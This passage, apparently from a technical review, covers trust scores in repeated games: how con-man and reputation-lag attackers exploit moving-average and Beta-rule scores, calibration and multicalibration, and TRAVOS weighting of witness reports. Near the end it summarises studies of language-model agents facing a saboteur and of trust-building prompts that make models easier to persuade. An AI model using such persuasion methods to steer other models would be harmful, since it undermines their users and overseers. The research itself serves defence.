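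The harm from wrongly lowering an opponent's trust score depends on how the opponent responds to the agent's defection. If the opponent overlooks it, one cooperative move usually restores the score when the update rate is 0.3. If the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat, the two can fall into the cycle of retaliation described earlier, possibly for the rest of the match.

### Defecting without losing trust

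The traitor considered so far defects in every round until the agent notices. A traitor can also space out its defections so that its trust score never falls below the threshold. A simple mathematical identity limits how many times it can defect this way.

The moving average can be written as

new score − old score = a × (outcome − old score).

When we sum this over N rounds, everything on the left cancels except the last score minus the first, which is between -1 and 1. Dividing by aN shows that the opponent's cooperation rate and mean trust score differ by at most 1/(aN). With a = 0.1, they are within 0.01 of each other after 1,000 rounds. In the long run they are equal, for any update rate and any pattern of play, including one designed to fool the agent.

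An opponent that keeps its score at or above a threshold h must therefore cooperate in at least a fraction h of rounds, and can defect in at most 1 − h. It can get near that limit by defecting whenever the score would stay at or above h, and cooperating otherwise. It then cooperates only when the score is below h/(1 − a), which raises the score to less than h + a. The score soon settles between h and h + a, so the opponent defects in at least a fraction 1 − h − a of rounds.

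The ceiling of 1 − h is the same at every update rate, but a slow rule lets the opponent get closer to it. With a threshold of 0.5, the opponent can keep defecting in about 45% of rounds at an update rate of 0.1, 40% at 0.2 and 33% at 0.3. At 0.5, it can defect once, from a score of exactly 1, and never again without losing the agent's trust. Raising the update rate from 0.1 to 0.3 shortens an all-out betrayal from seven rounds to two, but cuts sustained defection by only about a quarter. Among fairly slow rules, then, the update rate mainly affects how long one betrayal lasts, and the amount of defection an opponent can sustain depends mainly on the threshold.

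At the ceiling, the agent averages 3h points a round, or 1.5 with a threshold of 0.5. That is still more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. Withdrawing trust earlier helps the agent only if it makes the opponent behave better or if the agent can deal with someone else.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers the ceiling to 10%, but at an update rate of 0.1, nearly every mistake by an honest opponent would make the agent stop trusting it. A rate of 0.01 makes this much less common. The score of an opponent that errs 5% of the time then settles around 0.95 and typically strays from it by about 0.015, so it seldom falls below 0.9. If an opponent with a score of 1 starts defecting every round, the agent still notices after 11 rounds, because the score has less far to fall. But a stranger that starts at 0.5 has to cooperate 161 times before the agent first cooperates with it, and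 few opponents would keep cooperating that long without return.

### Cyclic cheating

An opponent can also let its score fall and then rebuild it. Salehi-Abari and White, in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* (2009), studied what they call the con-man attack, in which an opponent cooperates a set number of times, defects once and repeats the cycle. In their example, a miller, Bob, sends a baker, Carol, good flour for ten days. She doubles her daily order, and he sends bad flour the next day. Carol goes back to the original order, Bob sends good flour for another ten days, and the cycle continues indefinitely because Carol's rule ignores earlier betrayals.

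In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), the same researchers let the con-man choose a target score. It cooperates until its score reaches the target, defects once, and then rebuilds its score. They calculated how many times it must cooperate to recover from each defection in four published kinds of trust model, considering only the part of each model that uses direct experience.

Yu and Singh's model, which shows the idea most clearly, uses scores from −1 to 1. Each cooperation closes a fraction u of the gap between the score and 1, which multiplies the gap by 1 − u. A defection when the score is high divides the gap by 1 − d, where d is the size of the penalty. Undoing one defection therefore takes ln(1 − d)/ln(1 − u) cooperations, regardless of the target score or how many times the opponent has cheated before.

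Regret and FIRE also use scores from −1 to 1, and both give more weight to recent moves. Regret weights each move by its position in the record, so the hundredth move counts a hundred times as much as the first. In FIRE, a move's weight decays exponentially with its age, at a rate set by a memory parameter λ. The fourth kind, probabilistic models, uses the Beta rule.

The table compares the models at the same target, which is 0.8 on the scale from −1 to 1 and 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1.

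| Model | Cooperations that restore the score after one defection | Must the con-man know the settings? |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Singh | 2.1 with u = 0.1 and d = 0.2; 17.0 with u = 0.025 and d = 0.35 | yes |
| Regret | fewer than 9 | no |
| FIRE | 4.4 with λ = 4; 7.8 with λ = 32 | yes |
| Beta rule | 9 | no |

In practice the con-man rounds the number of cooperations up to a whole number. Under the Beta rule it cooperates T/(1 − T) times per defection, where T is the target, which gives a defection rate of 1 − T, the same ceiling as for the moving average. For Regret the number of cooperations stays below (1 + T)/(1 − T), which is the Beta formula converted to Regret's scale. The researchers rate all four models as vulnerable, with medium-level risk for Yu and Singh's model and FIRE because the con-man needs to know their settings, and high-level risk for the other two because it doesn't.

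The FIRE figures show why relying on a short memory is risky. Reducing λ makes the score drop more sharply after a defection, but the defection also fades sooner, so the con-man needs fewer good moves between betrayals. Regret has a different weakness. It favors recent moves, but each new move counts for less as the record grows. After 100 cooperations, it takes 42 consecutive defections to bring the score down to the middle of its scale, compared with 101 under the Beta rule.

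Severe penalties don't stop the attack either. In the 2009 simulations, Yu and Singh's model had a penalty ten times its reward (u = 0.05 and d = 0.5). Salehi-Abari and White tested cycles of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 cooperations, and the model eventually rated the con-man trustworthy in the three longest. Under the later formula, the break-even point is 13.5 cooperations.

The technical report *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* (2010) gives the full proofs. For three of the models, it assumes that the score is exactly at the target before each defection, although it may be slightly above, and notes in footnotes that this simplification needs more investigation. The conclusion about the Beta rule still holds, because if a record already meets the target, adding a batch of moves whose cooperation rate also meets the target can't bring it below.

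In the theorems, a model is vulnerable to exploitation if a malicious agent can be rated trustworthy, even if that agent gains nothing. In the simulations, the agent plays Tit-for-Tat whatever trust score it gives the con-man. With Axelrod's payoffs, the con-man would get 5 points for defecting and 0 in the next round, when the agent retaliates, which is one point less than the 6 it would get by cooperating twice. The con-man gains from the attack only against an agent that acts on its trust score and keeps cooperating while the score is high.

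Under the Beta rule, the score matches the con-man's actual rate of cooperation. It leaves out only the timing of his cheating, which is regular enough for the agent to predict. In the flour example, Bob also exploits value imbalance by cheating on the doubled order.

### How AER escapes a fixed cycle

Salehi-Abari and White's own rule, AER, modifies Yu and Singh's model so that earlier defections affect later trust updates. After each defection, AER multiplies the reward u by 1 − d and moves the penalty d a fixed fraction of the way towards 1. Trust falls further with every new defection and recovers more slowly afterwards. Alice, the other baker in their example, follows this policy. When Bob cheats her, she cuts her order below its original size and requires twice as many good deliveries before raising it. After five cycles, she cancels the contract.

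One setting in the 2010 simulations was u = 0.1, d = 0.2 and a fraction of 0.1. With these values, three cooperations always make up for a defection under Yu and Singh's rule. Under AER, the formula gives 4 cooperations after the first defection, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four. This number grows without limit because the reward shrinks towards zero and the penalty approaches 1, so any cycle of fixed length eventually becomes too short to make up for a defection.

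The proof doesn't rule out a con-man that lengthens its cycles. This one would need 123 cooperations to make up for five betrayals, and it could keep betraying the agent less and less often. Salehi-Abari and White present this as a virtue because the rule still allows forgiveness but becomes stricter each time. The outcome does seem reasonable for the agent, which gets long stretches of honest dealing in return for each loss.

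This strictness also penalizes honest opponents that make occasional mistakes. An opponent that makes a mistake every twentieth round cooperates 19 times in between. With the settings above, that is enough to recover from each of the first three mistakes but not from the fourth, and the opponent's score then declines with every further mistake. AER can't treat this opponent differently from a con-man with a cycle of 19, because both make the same moves.

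The 2009 version was more lenient. It let the reward grow back towards its original value while the opponent cooperated, and it tied the growth of the penalty to the current score. The 2010 proof covers a simpler rule in which the reward never recovers. A fixed cycle should eventually fail against the older version too, since its penalty never shrinks either, but the number of cooperations needed may grow much more slowly.

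### The reputation lag attack

Even a perfect update rule can't use reports that haven't arrived. Sirur and Muller's *The Reputation Lag Attack* (2019) gave the first formal model of how an opponent exploits this delay. Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen had earlier identified the attack and found it less profitable than other attacks in a simulated market. Sirur and Muller object that this test required the attacker to behave honestly at some point, and that it delayed only the buyer's discovery of the cheating, after which reports spread instantly.

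The model has a group of users and one attacker. Each pair of users communicates at random times, at a rate that can vary by pair, and one user tells the other everything it knows about the attacker. The attacker also gets random chances to deal honestly with a user of its choice, cheat one, or wait. A user accepts the interaction if its opinion of the attacker is favorable enough. That opinion improves with the number of honest deals the user knows of and worsens with the number of cheats, regardless of when they happened. A reputation lag attack succeeds if the attacker does better than it would have if every user had learned of each interaction immediately.

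Sirur and Muller prove that the attacker should make all its honest deals first, then wait, then cheat. In any plan where users accept every move, swapping a cheat with a later honest deal gives news of the deal more time to spread and news of the cheat less, so no user ends up thinking worse of the attacker. Repeating such swaps leads to a plan in that order. The argument depends on old deals counting as much as new ones. If reputations faded with time, waiting would also use up some of the goodwill the deals had earned.

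They also prove that faster communication among users never helps an attacker that has begun to cheat, provided everyone already knows about its honest deals. Until then, faster communication can help the attacker by spreading its good reputation.

Sirur and Muller's last theorem is that deciding whether an attacker can cheat a given number of times without any honest deals is NP-hard, even if the attacker could foresee every conversation. This means that no efficient method is known that solves every case. They outline a proof that such a method would also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. They conclude that an optimal attacker is computationally infeasible, but this offers users little protection, since an attacker can do a lot of damage without the best possible plan.

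In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) ran their main experiments on simulated networks of 400 users with about 3,900 links. Each link carried one conversation per unit of time on average, or about 4,000 across the network. A user refused to deal with the attacker once the cheats it knew of outnumbered the honest deals by more than four. An attacker that made no honest deals could therefore cheat five times in total if news spread instantly, and five times per user, or 2,000 times in total, if news never spread.

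An attacker that picked victims at random and only cheated came close to one extreme or the other, depending on its speed. Slow attackers did about as well as they would have without lag. The number of successful cheats rose steeply at around 4,000 attacker actions per unit of time, which matched the rate of all the users' conversations combined, and then leveled off near 2,000.

Mixing in honest deals at random gained the attacker almost nothing from the lag. At the highest speed tested, 64 honest deals allowed 64.2 extra cheats on average and 256 allowed 256.0, or about one cheat per deal, the same as in a system with no lag. Waiting at random moments left the attacker worse off, because news of its cheats spread in the meantime.

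The order recommended by the theorem made a large difference. News of a deal took 0.835 units of time on average to reach every user, so an attacker needed to wait only about one unit after its last deal before cheating. An attacker that had made 64 deals and was fast enough then came close to the maximum of 27,600 cheats, or 69 per user. Without lag, the same deals would have allowed 69 cheats in total.

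More elaborate tactics helped less. Attackers that avoided well-connected users, who might spread bad news faster, gained slightly at low speeds and lost slightly at some higher ones. On more uniform networks, avoiding them made almost no difference. Knowing in advance which users would refuse mainly helped attackers of medium speed. The fastest attackers didn't need this information because they could tolerate hundreds of thousands of refusals.

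How realistic this is depends on how fast an attacker can act compared with how often people talk. If each pair of linked users talks once a week, the steep part of the curve lies at about 570 attempts a day. A program could make that many attempts, and perhaps a large seller could too, but an ordinary person couldn't.

The maximum of 27,600 also depends on very forgiving victims. Users in the simulation give their own experience no more weight than other people's. A user who has heard of 64 honest deals, most of them with other users, lets the attacker cheat it 69 times before refusing. Real victims would presumably stop much sooner, so the figure is better read as an upper limit in the model than as a forecast. The attack without honest deals depends less on forgiving victims. Each still accepts five cheats, but the attacker gains mainly by reaching many users before they have shared their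 experiences.

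## When a trust score is wrong: calibration overall and by subset

A trust score can be wrong even when every report has arrived and the opponent hasn't changed its behavior for a long time. A single round can't reveal the error, because any score strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with either move. To detect it, the agent has to compare many scores with the outcomes that followed.

### Calibration and the Brier score

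The usual standard for trust scores is calibration. Scores are calibrated if opponents cooperated in about 70% of the rounds in which the score was about 0.7, and the match is as close at every other score the agent used. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, take this definition from the statistician Philip Dawid, who was writing about forecasts of rain. They also quote Philip Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios, of which only 15% came true.

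Calibrated scores can still be useless. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another always predicts 50%. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score tells them apart. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster gets 0 and the second 0.25. The Brier score is exactly the sum of two parts:

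Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

Rounds are first grouped by the trust score the agent gave. The calibration score is the squared gap between each group's trust score and its cooperation rate, averaged over all rounds. The refinement score is the average variance of the outcomes within those groups. It is low when the trust scores separate rounds that end in cooperation from rounds that end in defection.

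Tit-for-Tat's implicit forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.32 against an opponent that cooperates at random 80% of the time. Half of that, 0.16, is refinement, which no forecaster could avoid against random moves. The other 0.16 is calibration error, which arises because Tit-for-Tat treats the last move as certain to repeat.

### An accurate average that hides a deceptive fifth

Suppose an agent gives every opponent a score of 0.8. Four fifths of them cooperate 95% of the time. The other fifth earned the same score by behaving well earlier, but now cooperate 20% of the time. The average cooperation rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the scores are perfectly calibrated overall.

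The subset calibration error is the gap between the mean trust score and the actual cooperation rate within a named group. Here the agent overrates the deceptive fifth by 0.6 and underrates everyone else by 0.15, and the two errors cancel in the overall average because the second group is four times as large. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent that cooperates with a deceptive opponent expects 2.4 points a round but averages 0.6.

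The Brier score is 0.16. Scoring the two groups at 0.95 and 0.2 would reduce it to 0.07, with all of the improvement in refinement. But 0.16 is also the best possible Brier score when every opponent cooperates at random 80% of the time, so a reader can't detect the problem from the score alone.

Some of the error is unavoidable at first. Suppose the agent knows both cooperation rates and the size of each group, but not which group each opponent belongs to. By Bayes' rule, one cooperation raises an opponent's score to 0.91 and one defection lowers it to 0.35. The scores are still calibrated overall, and the Brier score for the next round falls to 0.11. But the deceptive fifth have a mean score of 0.46, still 0.26 too high. No forecaster with the same information could do better, because one deceptive opponent in five cooperated in that round and looks honest.

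### Multicalibration and its limits

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration out of concern for fairness in decisions such as lending. A bank that assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan is calibrated for that community, but it harms the members who would certainly repay. With trust scores, the same averaging benefits the least trustworthy opponents.

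Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated, within a set tolerance, inside every group on a predefined list of possibly overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly corrects the predictions for groups where they are miscalibrated. It can start from any existing predictor without making it less accurate. A longer list of groups requires only a little more data, but small groups require a lot. In the simplest bound, which the paper improves on, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the data required by 64.

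The agent must also be able to tell who is in a group when it calculates the score. "Opponents that defected in round 1" and "opponents met fewer than ten times" meet this requirement, but "opponents that will betray me" doesn't. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that nobody should expect accuracy on a group that can be identified only in hindsight. The deceptive fifth are such a group until their moves reveal them.

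The guarantee also assumes a fixed population whose outcomes don't depend on the predictions. This limit matters more when opponents are strategic, because an opponent that knows which groups the agent tracks can behave in a way that places it in a trusted group, and then defect.

### When the stakes differ

The value imbalance described earlier creates a similar error. Suppose a small deal earns the agent $1 if the opponent is honest and costs it $1 otherwise, and a large deal earns or costs it $20. An opponent is honest in 90 small deals and dishonest in 10 large ones, which are spread through the series. Its score of 0.9 matches the share of deals in which it is honest. At that score, the expected profit from a large deal appears to be 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $20 = $16, so the agent accepts it and loses $20. Overall, the agent makes $90 on small deals and loses $200 on large ones.

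The score is 0.1 too low for small deals and 0.9 too high for large ones. This error is much easier to correct than the last, because the agent knows the size of a deal before agreeing to it. Suppose it keeps a separate Beta score for large deals, with a threshold of 0.5. The first dishonest large deal lowers that score to 1/3, so the agent declines the other nine and ends up $70 ahead. But each score then has less evidence behind it, so an honest opponent that makes a mistake in its first large deal also loses the agent's trust for large deals.

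### Where lasting errors come from

A moving average can't keep overrating the same opponent by 0.6 because, as the last section showed, its mean score for an opponent approaches the opponent's cooperation rate in the long run, whatever the opponent does. In a match of 25 rounds with an update rate of 0.1, the two can still differ by as much as 0.4, and even when they are equal, the score can be wrong in every round.

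Against an opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection, a trust score computed as a moving average with an update rate of 0.3 settles at about 0.59 before each defection and 0.41 before each cooperation. Its mean of 0.5 matches the opponent's cooperation rate, but its Brier score is about 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. The score rises after each cooperation, which suits an opponent whose cooperation rate changes slowly, but this opponent always defects next.

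All of this error is calibration error, because the scores separate the two kinds of round perfectly but have the wrong values. Foster and Hart's simple remedy is to replace each score with the average outcome on earlier occasions when the agent gave that score. They prove that this eventually lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. With scores rounded to one decimal place, the agent would soon replace 0.6 with 0 and 0.4 with 1.

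The correction lowers the agent's payoff even though it makes the forecast perfect, because the threshold rule uses that forecast poorly against this opponent. With a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected agent cooperates whenever the opponent defects and defects whenever the opponent cooperates, averaging 2.5 points a round. The corrected agent matches the opponent's moves and averages 2. Always defecting would average 3, since this opponent's moves never depend on the agent's.

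A Bayesian agent can also go wrong if its list of possible opponents is incomplete. Suppose the list contains only the two types from the earlier example, which cooperate 95% and 20% of the time, and the agent meets an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time. This opponent's record fits neither type well, but the 95% type is more likely to produce it. After 100 rounds the agent is almost certain that it faces the 95% type, so its score is 0.25 too high, and further rounds make it more certain. An opponent that knew the list could defect in just under 36% of rounds and still get a score near 0.95.

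Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian's forecasts are calibrated except on sequences to which the Bayesian's own prior gives probability zero, as Foster and Vohra explain in a 1997 paper on learning in games. Under the two-type list, a record that settles at 70% cooperation has probability zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts for it.

A bad prior does less lasting harm if it allows for the truth. A Beta rule that starts with 80 imaginary cooperations and 20 imaginary defections still gives a constant defector a score of 0.67 after 20 rounds, but the score eventually approaches 0.

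Opponents that react to their scores are the hardest case. Suppose an opponent can work out its score before it moves, and defects if the score is at least 0.5 but cooperates otherwise. Any score the agent calculates will then differ from the outcome by at least 0.5. If the agent's threshold is also 0.5, this rule is a natural way to exploit the agent.

### Calibration against any opponent

Randomizing solves this forecasting problem. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who can't randomize will do badly on some sequence of outcomes, while one who can randomize can match forecasts to frequencies as closely as it likes on any sequence. The opponent may know the agent's method and everything that has happened so far, but it must move without seeing the current random draw. If the agent randomly picks 0.49 or 0.51, the opponent just described no longer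 knows which side of 0.5 the score is on.

Foster and Vohra later gave a short proof that treats forecasting as a zero-sum game, with the calibration score as the forecaster's loss. If the opponent had to reveal its strategy, which may be random, the forecaster could calculate the chance of cooperation in each round and announce it to the nearest 1/k, for some large k. Its calibration score would be small over enough rounds. The minimax theorem implies that, in such a game with finitely many strategies, a forecaster that may randomize can guarantee the same expected loss without seeing the opponent's strategy first.

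The calibration guarantee is weak in short matches. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, show that the calibration error beyond a fixed tolerance generally shrinks no faster than 1/√T over T rounds. Ignoring constants, this rate gives an error of 0.2 after 25 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

Even perfect calibration doesn't prevent exploitation. As Foster and Vohra point out, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test. Calibration means that past forecasts match past frequencies, which is little help to an agent trying to predict its opponent's next move.

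Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, studied an agent that forms calibrated forecasts and takes the best action given each one. They showed that the most an opponent can earn against this agent in the long run is the Stackelberg value, which is what the opponent could earn by openly committing to a policy and letting the agent respond. The opponent can earn this much even if it starts out not knowing the agent's payoffs.

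Suppose a buyer gains $1 from an honest deal, loses $1 if cheated, and gets nothing by walking away. The seller makes $1 from an honest deal and $3 from cheating. The buyer should deal whenever the chance of honesty is above 1/2. If the seller is honest slightly more than half the time, the buyer keeps dealing but gains almost nothing, even though its forecast of the seller's honesty is right throughout. The seller averages nearly $2 a deal, compared with $1 if it were always honest.

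In the long run, the theorem does rule out a worse outcome for the buyer, in which a seller keeps the buyer's forecast high while cheating every time and makes $3 a deal. Calibration therefore removes the lasting profit from being misjudged, but a seller can still profit by being only as honest as the buyer requires. Similarly, the earlier ceiling on defections against a moving average limits how often a seller can cheat but still lets it profit from cheating up to that limit.

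### Telling slow from miscalibrated

Holding the opponent's conduct constant shows whether a trust score is slow or miscalibrated, because only a slow score's error will then shrink.

After an opponent switches from constant cooperation to constant defection, a moving average with an update rate of 0.1 and a score of 1 is wrong by 1 at first and by 0.12 after 20 rounds. The Beta rule, after 100 cooperations, is still wrong by 0.5 after 100 defections and by 0.09 after 1,000. Both are slow to adjust, and the Beta rule is so slow that an agent using it in a short match would never notice the switch. The Bayesian agent with the incomplete list is miscalibrated, because its error settles at 0.25.

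A reputation system could meet all four requirements in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence* (Hazard and Singh, 2009) and still score everyone too high. The first three are that the system should be accurate, converge quickly, and reach the same final value whatever the initial beliefs. The paper measures accuracy by comparing an opponent's next reputation with the value it eventually approaches, which may not be the right one. The fourth is that better partners should end up with better reputations, but this checks only their order.

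A trust score that is calibrated over a whole history can also be slow to reflect a change in behavior, since a long accurate stretch makes up for a short inaccurate one. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore define adaptive calibration, which applies to every interval of rounds separately. Their forecasting method's calibration error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the interval's length, so the guarantee is weak for the first few rounds of a betrayal.

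The distinction between slowness and miscalibration is harder to apply to a cyclic cheater. Suppose an opponent repeatedly cooperates ten times and then defects once, and its trust score is a moving average with an update rate of 0.1. The score climbs from 0.85 to 0.95 over the ten cooperations, and then the opponent defects. If each defection counts as a change of conduct, the score is slow, because its error shrinks after every change until the cheater renews it. But the same errors recur in every eleven-round cycle, so the score is miscalibrated if the whole cycle counts as constant conduct.

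The second description is more useful because it points to a remedy that works. Raising the update rate to 0.5 would not help, since the score would be above 0.999 just before each defection. But a separate score for rounds that follow ten cooperations in a row would fall towards 0. Foster and Vohra describe a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster can be calibrated on all such subsets at once, as long as a countable list of rules selects them from past play. If the cheater instead defects at random with probability 1/11, there is no pattern to find, so a score of 0.91 is correct and the agent can only decide whether that is good enough.

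### How language models form trust scores

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents built on language models can identify a hostile partner and use what they learn. Five agents negotiated over five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent, the saboteur, secretly wanted no deal. Every game contained deals that all four honest agents could accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote. The same agents played 20 different games in a row, and only their trust scores carried over from one to the next.

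The agents formed these scores in one of three ways. In the first, the model counted good and bad behavior, and a Beta rule with a forgetting factor of 0.9 converted the counts into a score. In the other two, the model rated each partner, either on a fixed rubric of five measures or by its own criteria, and then updated a moving average with an update rate of 0.3. All scores started at 0.5. The main analysis covers two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. The other models mostly reached agreement too often for trust to help, or accepted deals below their own minimum.

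The table shows how often honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in games where two of the honest agents were hard bargainers. The ranges cover agents with and without guidance on using the scores, and the Beta rule's ranges cover both models together.

| Method | Gemini ranks saboteur lowest | Grok ranks saboteur lowest | Saboteur's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta rule | 89.5–95.4% | 89.5–95.4% | 0.42–0.51 |
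| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% | 0.39–0.48 |
| Model's own criteria | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% | 0.19–0.20 for Gemini; 0.62 for Grok without guidance |

The Beta rule was the most dependable of the three at ranking agents, since it was never far behind the best. But a rule can rank agents correctly and still give them poorly calibrated scores. An agent with a trust threshold of 0.5 would trust a saboteur scored at 0.51, even if every honest partner scored higher. The Beta scores stayed near the starting value because the models reported much less bad behavior by the saboteur than good behavior by the others. Sarker and colleagues did not measure calibration, which would have been difficult because their scores represent general trustworthiness, not the probability of a particular move.

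Even with good rankings, agents who saw their scores without advice on how to use them never reached agreement at a significantly higher rate than agents with no scores. Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with the same scores, under any instructions for using them, and the rate it actually reached.

The experiment couldn't test every possible instruction, so it estimated a lower bound by giving Grok agents the scores formed without guidance and then telling the agents how to use them. The table gives agreement rates in games with one hard bargainer.

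| Condition | Beta rule | Rubric | Model's own criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without guidance | 35.5% | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| The same scores with guidance | 66.0% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Scores formed and used with guidance | 68.5% | 58.0% | 68.5% |

The first two rows differ by 16.5 to 30.5 points, and all three differences are statistically significant. They somewhat overstate the benefit of trust, because agents with no scores reached agreement in 45.5% of games, more often than those in the first row. Agents with guidance and random scores reached agreement in 55.5%. In games with two hard bargainers, the gap was only 3.5 to 8 points and was not significant.

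Better trust estimates did not significantly improve outcomes in either setting (last two rows). With the rubric, the saboteur came last in 98.1% of assessments instead of 93.1%, but agreement fell by 7 points. With two hard bargainers, the share for Grok's own criteria rose from 75.1% to 89.2%, and agreement rose by 3.5 points. The margins of error are around 10 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The scores did need to contain some information. In all six comparisons, Grok did 12.5 to 17 points better with its earlier scores than with every score fixed at 0.5, given the same guidance.

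Guidance helped Gemini much less, although its own criteria identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok's did. In about 90% of its failed games with two hard bargainers, one of them joined the saboteur in voting down an honest proposal that every honest agent could have accepted. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it almost never noted in its private reasoning that its vote would decide the outcome.

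An agent that gives a saboteur a low score may still be unsafe in other respects. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared three ways of measuring one model's trust in another, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. They asked 18 questions from a psychological trust scale, ran 36 investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000, and tested whether a single message from the partner could change the model's answer to a contentious question or a comparison of two politicians. Before each test, they tried to build trust through small talk, a scripted conversation or a system prompt describing an existing relationship.

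All three approaches made the models easier to persuade, although the persuasive messages stayed the same. The other measures often did not reflect this change. Across 24 versions of the approaches, persuasion on contentious questions had correlations of −0.14 to −0.26 with the investment results and −0.17 to 0.13 with the questionnaire scales. The strongest negative correlation, −0.54, was between reported faith in the partner and investment at $1,000.

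These correlations use averages over the three models and cover only 24 versions. Persuasion is also an imperfect measure of vulnerability, because changing an answer after reading an argument can be reasonable. Still, Buyl and colleagues have good grounds for warning that questionnaires and classical trust games can miss this vulnerability. When they combined small talk with a system prompt describing a mentoring relationship, the models changed their answers to contentious questions 25.4 percentage points more often than without any trust-building. But the models' investments in the $100,000 games fell by 8.6 points, so a tester who relied on those games would have concluded that the models had become more cautious.

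## Reports from other agents as help and as a point of attack

An agent that relies only on its own experience usually has to lose to a new opponent before it learns to distrust that opponent. Reports from witnesses can prevent some of these losses. Suppose 20 agents use the Beta rule with a trust threshold of 0.5 and, one after another, meet an opponent that always defects. If they don't share their experience, each starts with a trust of 0.5 in the opponent and cooperates once, so the opponent exploits all 20. If the first victim's report reaches the others immediately, they start with a trust of 1/3 and refuse to cooperate, so the opponent exploits only the first agent.

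Reports from other agents speed up an agent's first judgment of an opponent, but they can slow the revision of that judgment if the opponent changes its behavior. Suppose an agent stops cooperating once an opponent's defections outnumber its cooperations. The agent has seen the opponent cooperate 20 times, and ten witnesses truthfully report another 20 cooperations each. On its own evidence, the agent would stop cooperating after 21 defections. With the reports included, it would stop after 221, or sooner if the witnesses also see the opponent defecting and send new reports.

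Adding up counts in this way also assumes that the opponent treats everyone alike and that witnesses tell the truth. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) proposed a method for agents that can't rely on either assumption. The agent judges each witness by how well that witness's earlier reports matched what the agent later saw.

### How TRAVOS weighs a report

A TRAVOS agent first scores an opponent from its own evidence, using the ordinary Beta rule. If the opponent cooperated in one of their two meetings, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

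The agent then calculates its confidence in that score, which is the probability that the opponent's true cooperation rate is within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is 0.20 for a stranger, 0.30 after these two meetings and 0.95 after 18 cooperations in a row. If the opponent cooperates half the time, the agent needs more than 90 meetings to reach 0.95. The agent asks for reports only if its confidence is below a set minimum, so false reports can't affect it when it has enough experience of its own.

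One honest witness reports 1 cooperation and 9 defections, and one lying witness reports 9 cooperations and 1 defection. If the agent simply added both reports to its own counts, it would have 11 of each and the score would stay at 0.5.

Instead, the agent checks each witness's record. It converts the new report to a Beta score, 0.17 for the honest witness and 0.83 for the liar, and places it in one of five bands (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on). It then looks up its earlier dealings that followed a report from the same witness in the same band. Suppose there are 20 for each witness, and the opponent cooperated in 1 of the 20 after the honest witness's bad reports and 4 of the 20 after the liar's good ones. Each set of outcomes gives a Beta distribution for the true cooperation rate after such reports. The witness's accuracy, ρ, is the share of that distribution inside the band, which is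 0.94 for the honest witness and almost exactly 0 for the liar.

The agent uses ρ to pull each report towards a state of no information, in which the Beta distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (reported deviation − 0.289).

Finally, it converts the result back into counts. For an adjusted mean E and an adjusted standard deviation s, the number of cooperations is (E² − E³)/s² − E − 1. Replacing E with 1 − E in this formula gives the number of defections.

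| Source | Cooperations and defections reported | Accuracy | Cooperations and defections used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 1 and 1 | – | 1 and 1 |
| Honest witness | 1 and 9 | 0.94 | 0.98 and 7.66 |
| Lying witness | 9 and 1 | 0.00 | 0 and 0 |

The agent now counts 2.98 cooperations and 9.66 defections, including the Beta rule's imaginary pair. The score is 2.98/12.64, or 0.24, so the agent defects.

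Adjusting the deviation stops a witness from gaining much weight by inflating its counts. A witness with no record has an accuracy of 0.2, because a fifth of the uniform distribution lies in each band. Its report of 9 cooperations in 10 moves counts as 0.9 of a move, and a report of 9,000 in 10,000 counts as only 1.5 moves.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 sellers, whose cooperation rates ran from 0 to 1. Lying witnesses reported the reverse of what they had seen. The researchers compared TRAVOS with an extension of the Beta reputation system that ignores reports far from the average. When half the witnesses lied, both methods estimated the rates better than a constant guess of 0.5. TRAVOS's error fell as the agent gained experience of the witnesses, while the extension's error stayed the same. When every witness lied, both methods did worse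 than the constant guess, though TRAVOS had the smaller error of the two.

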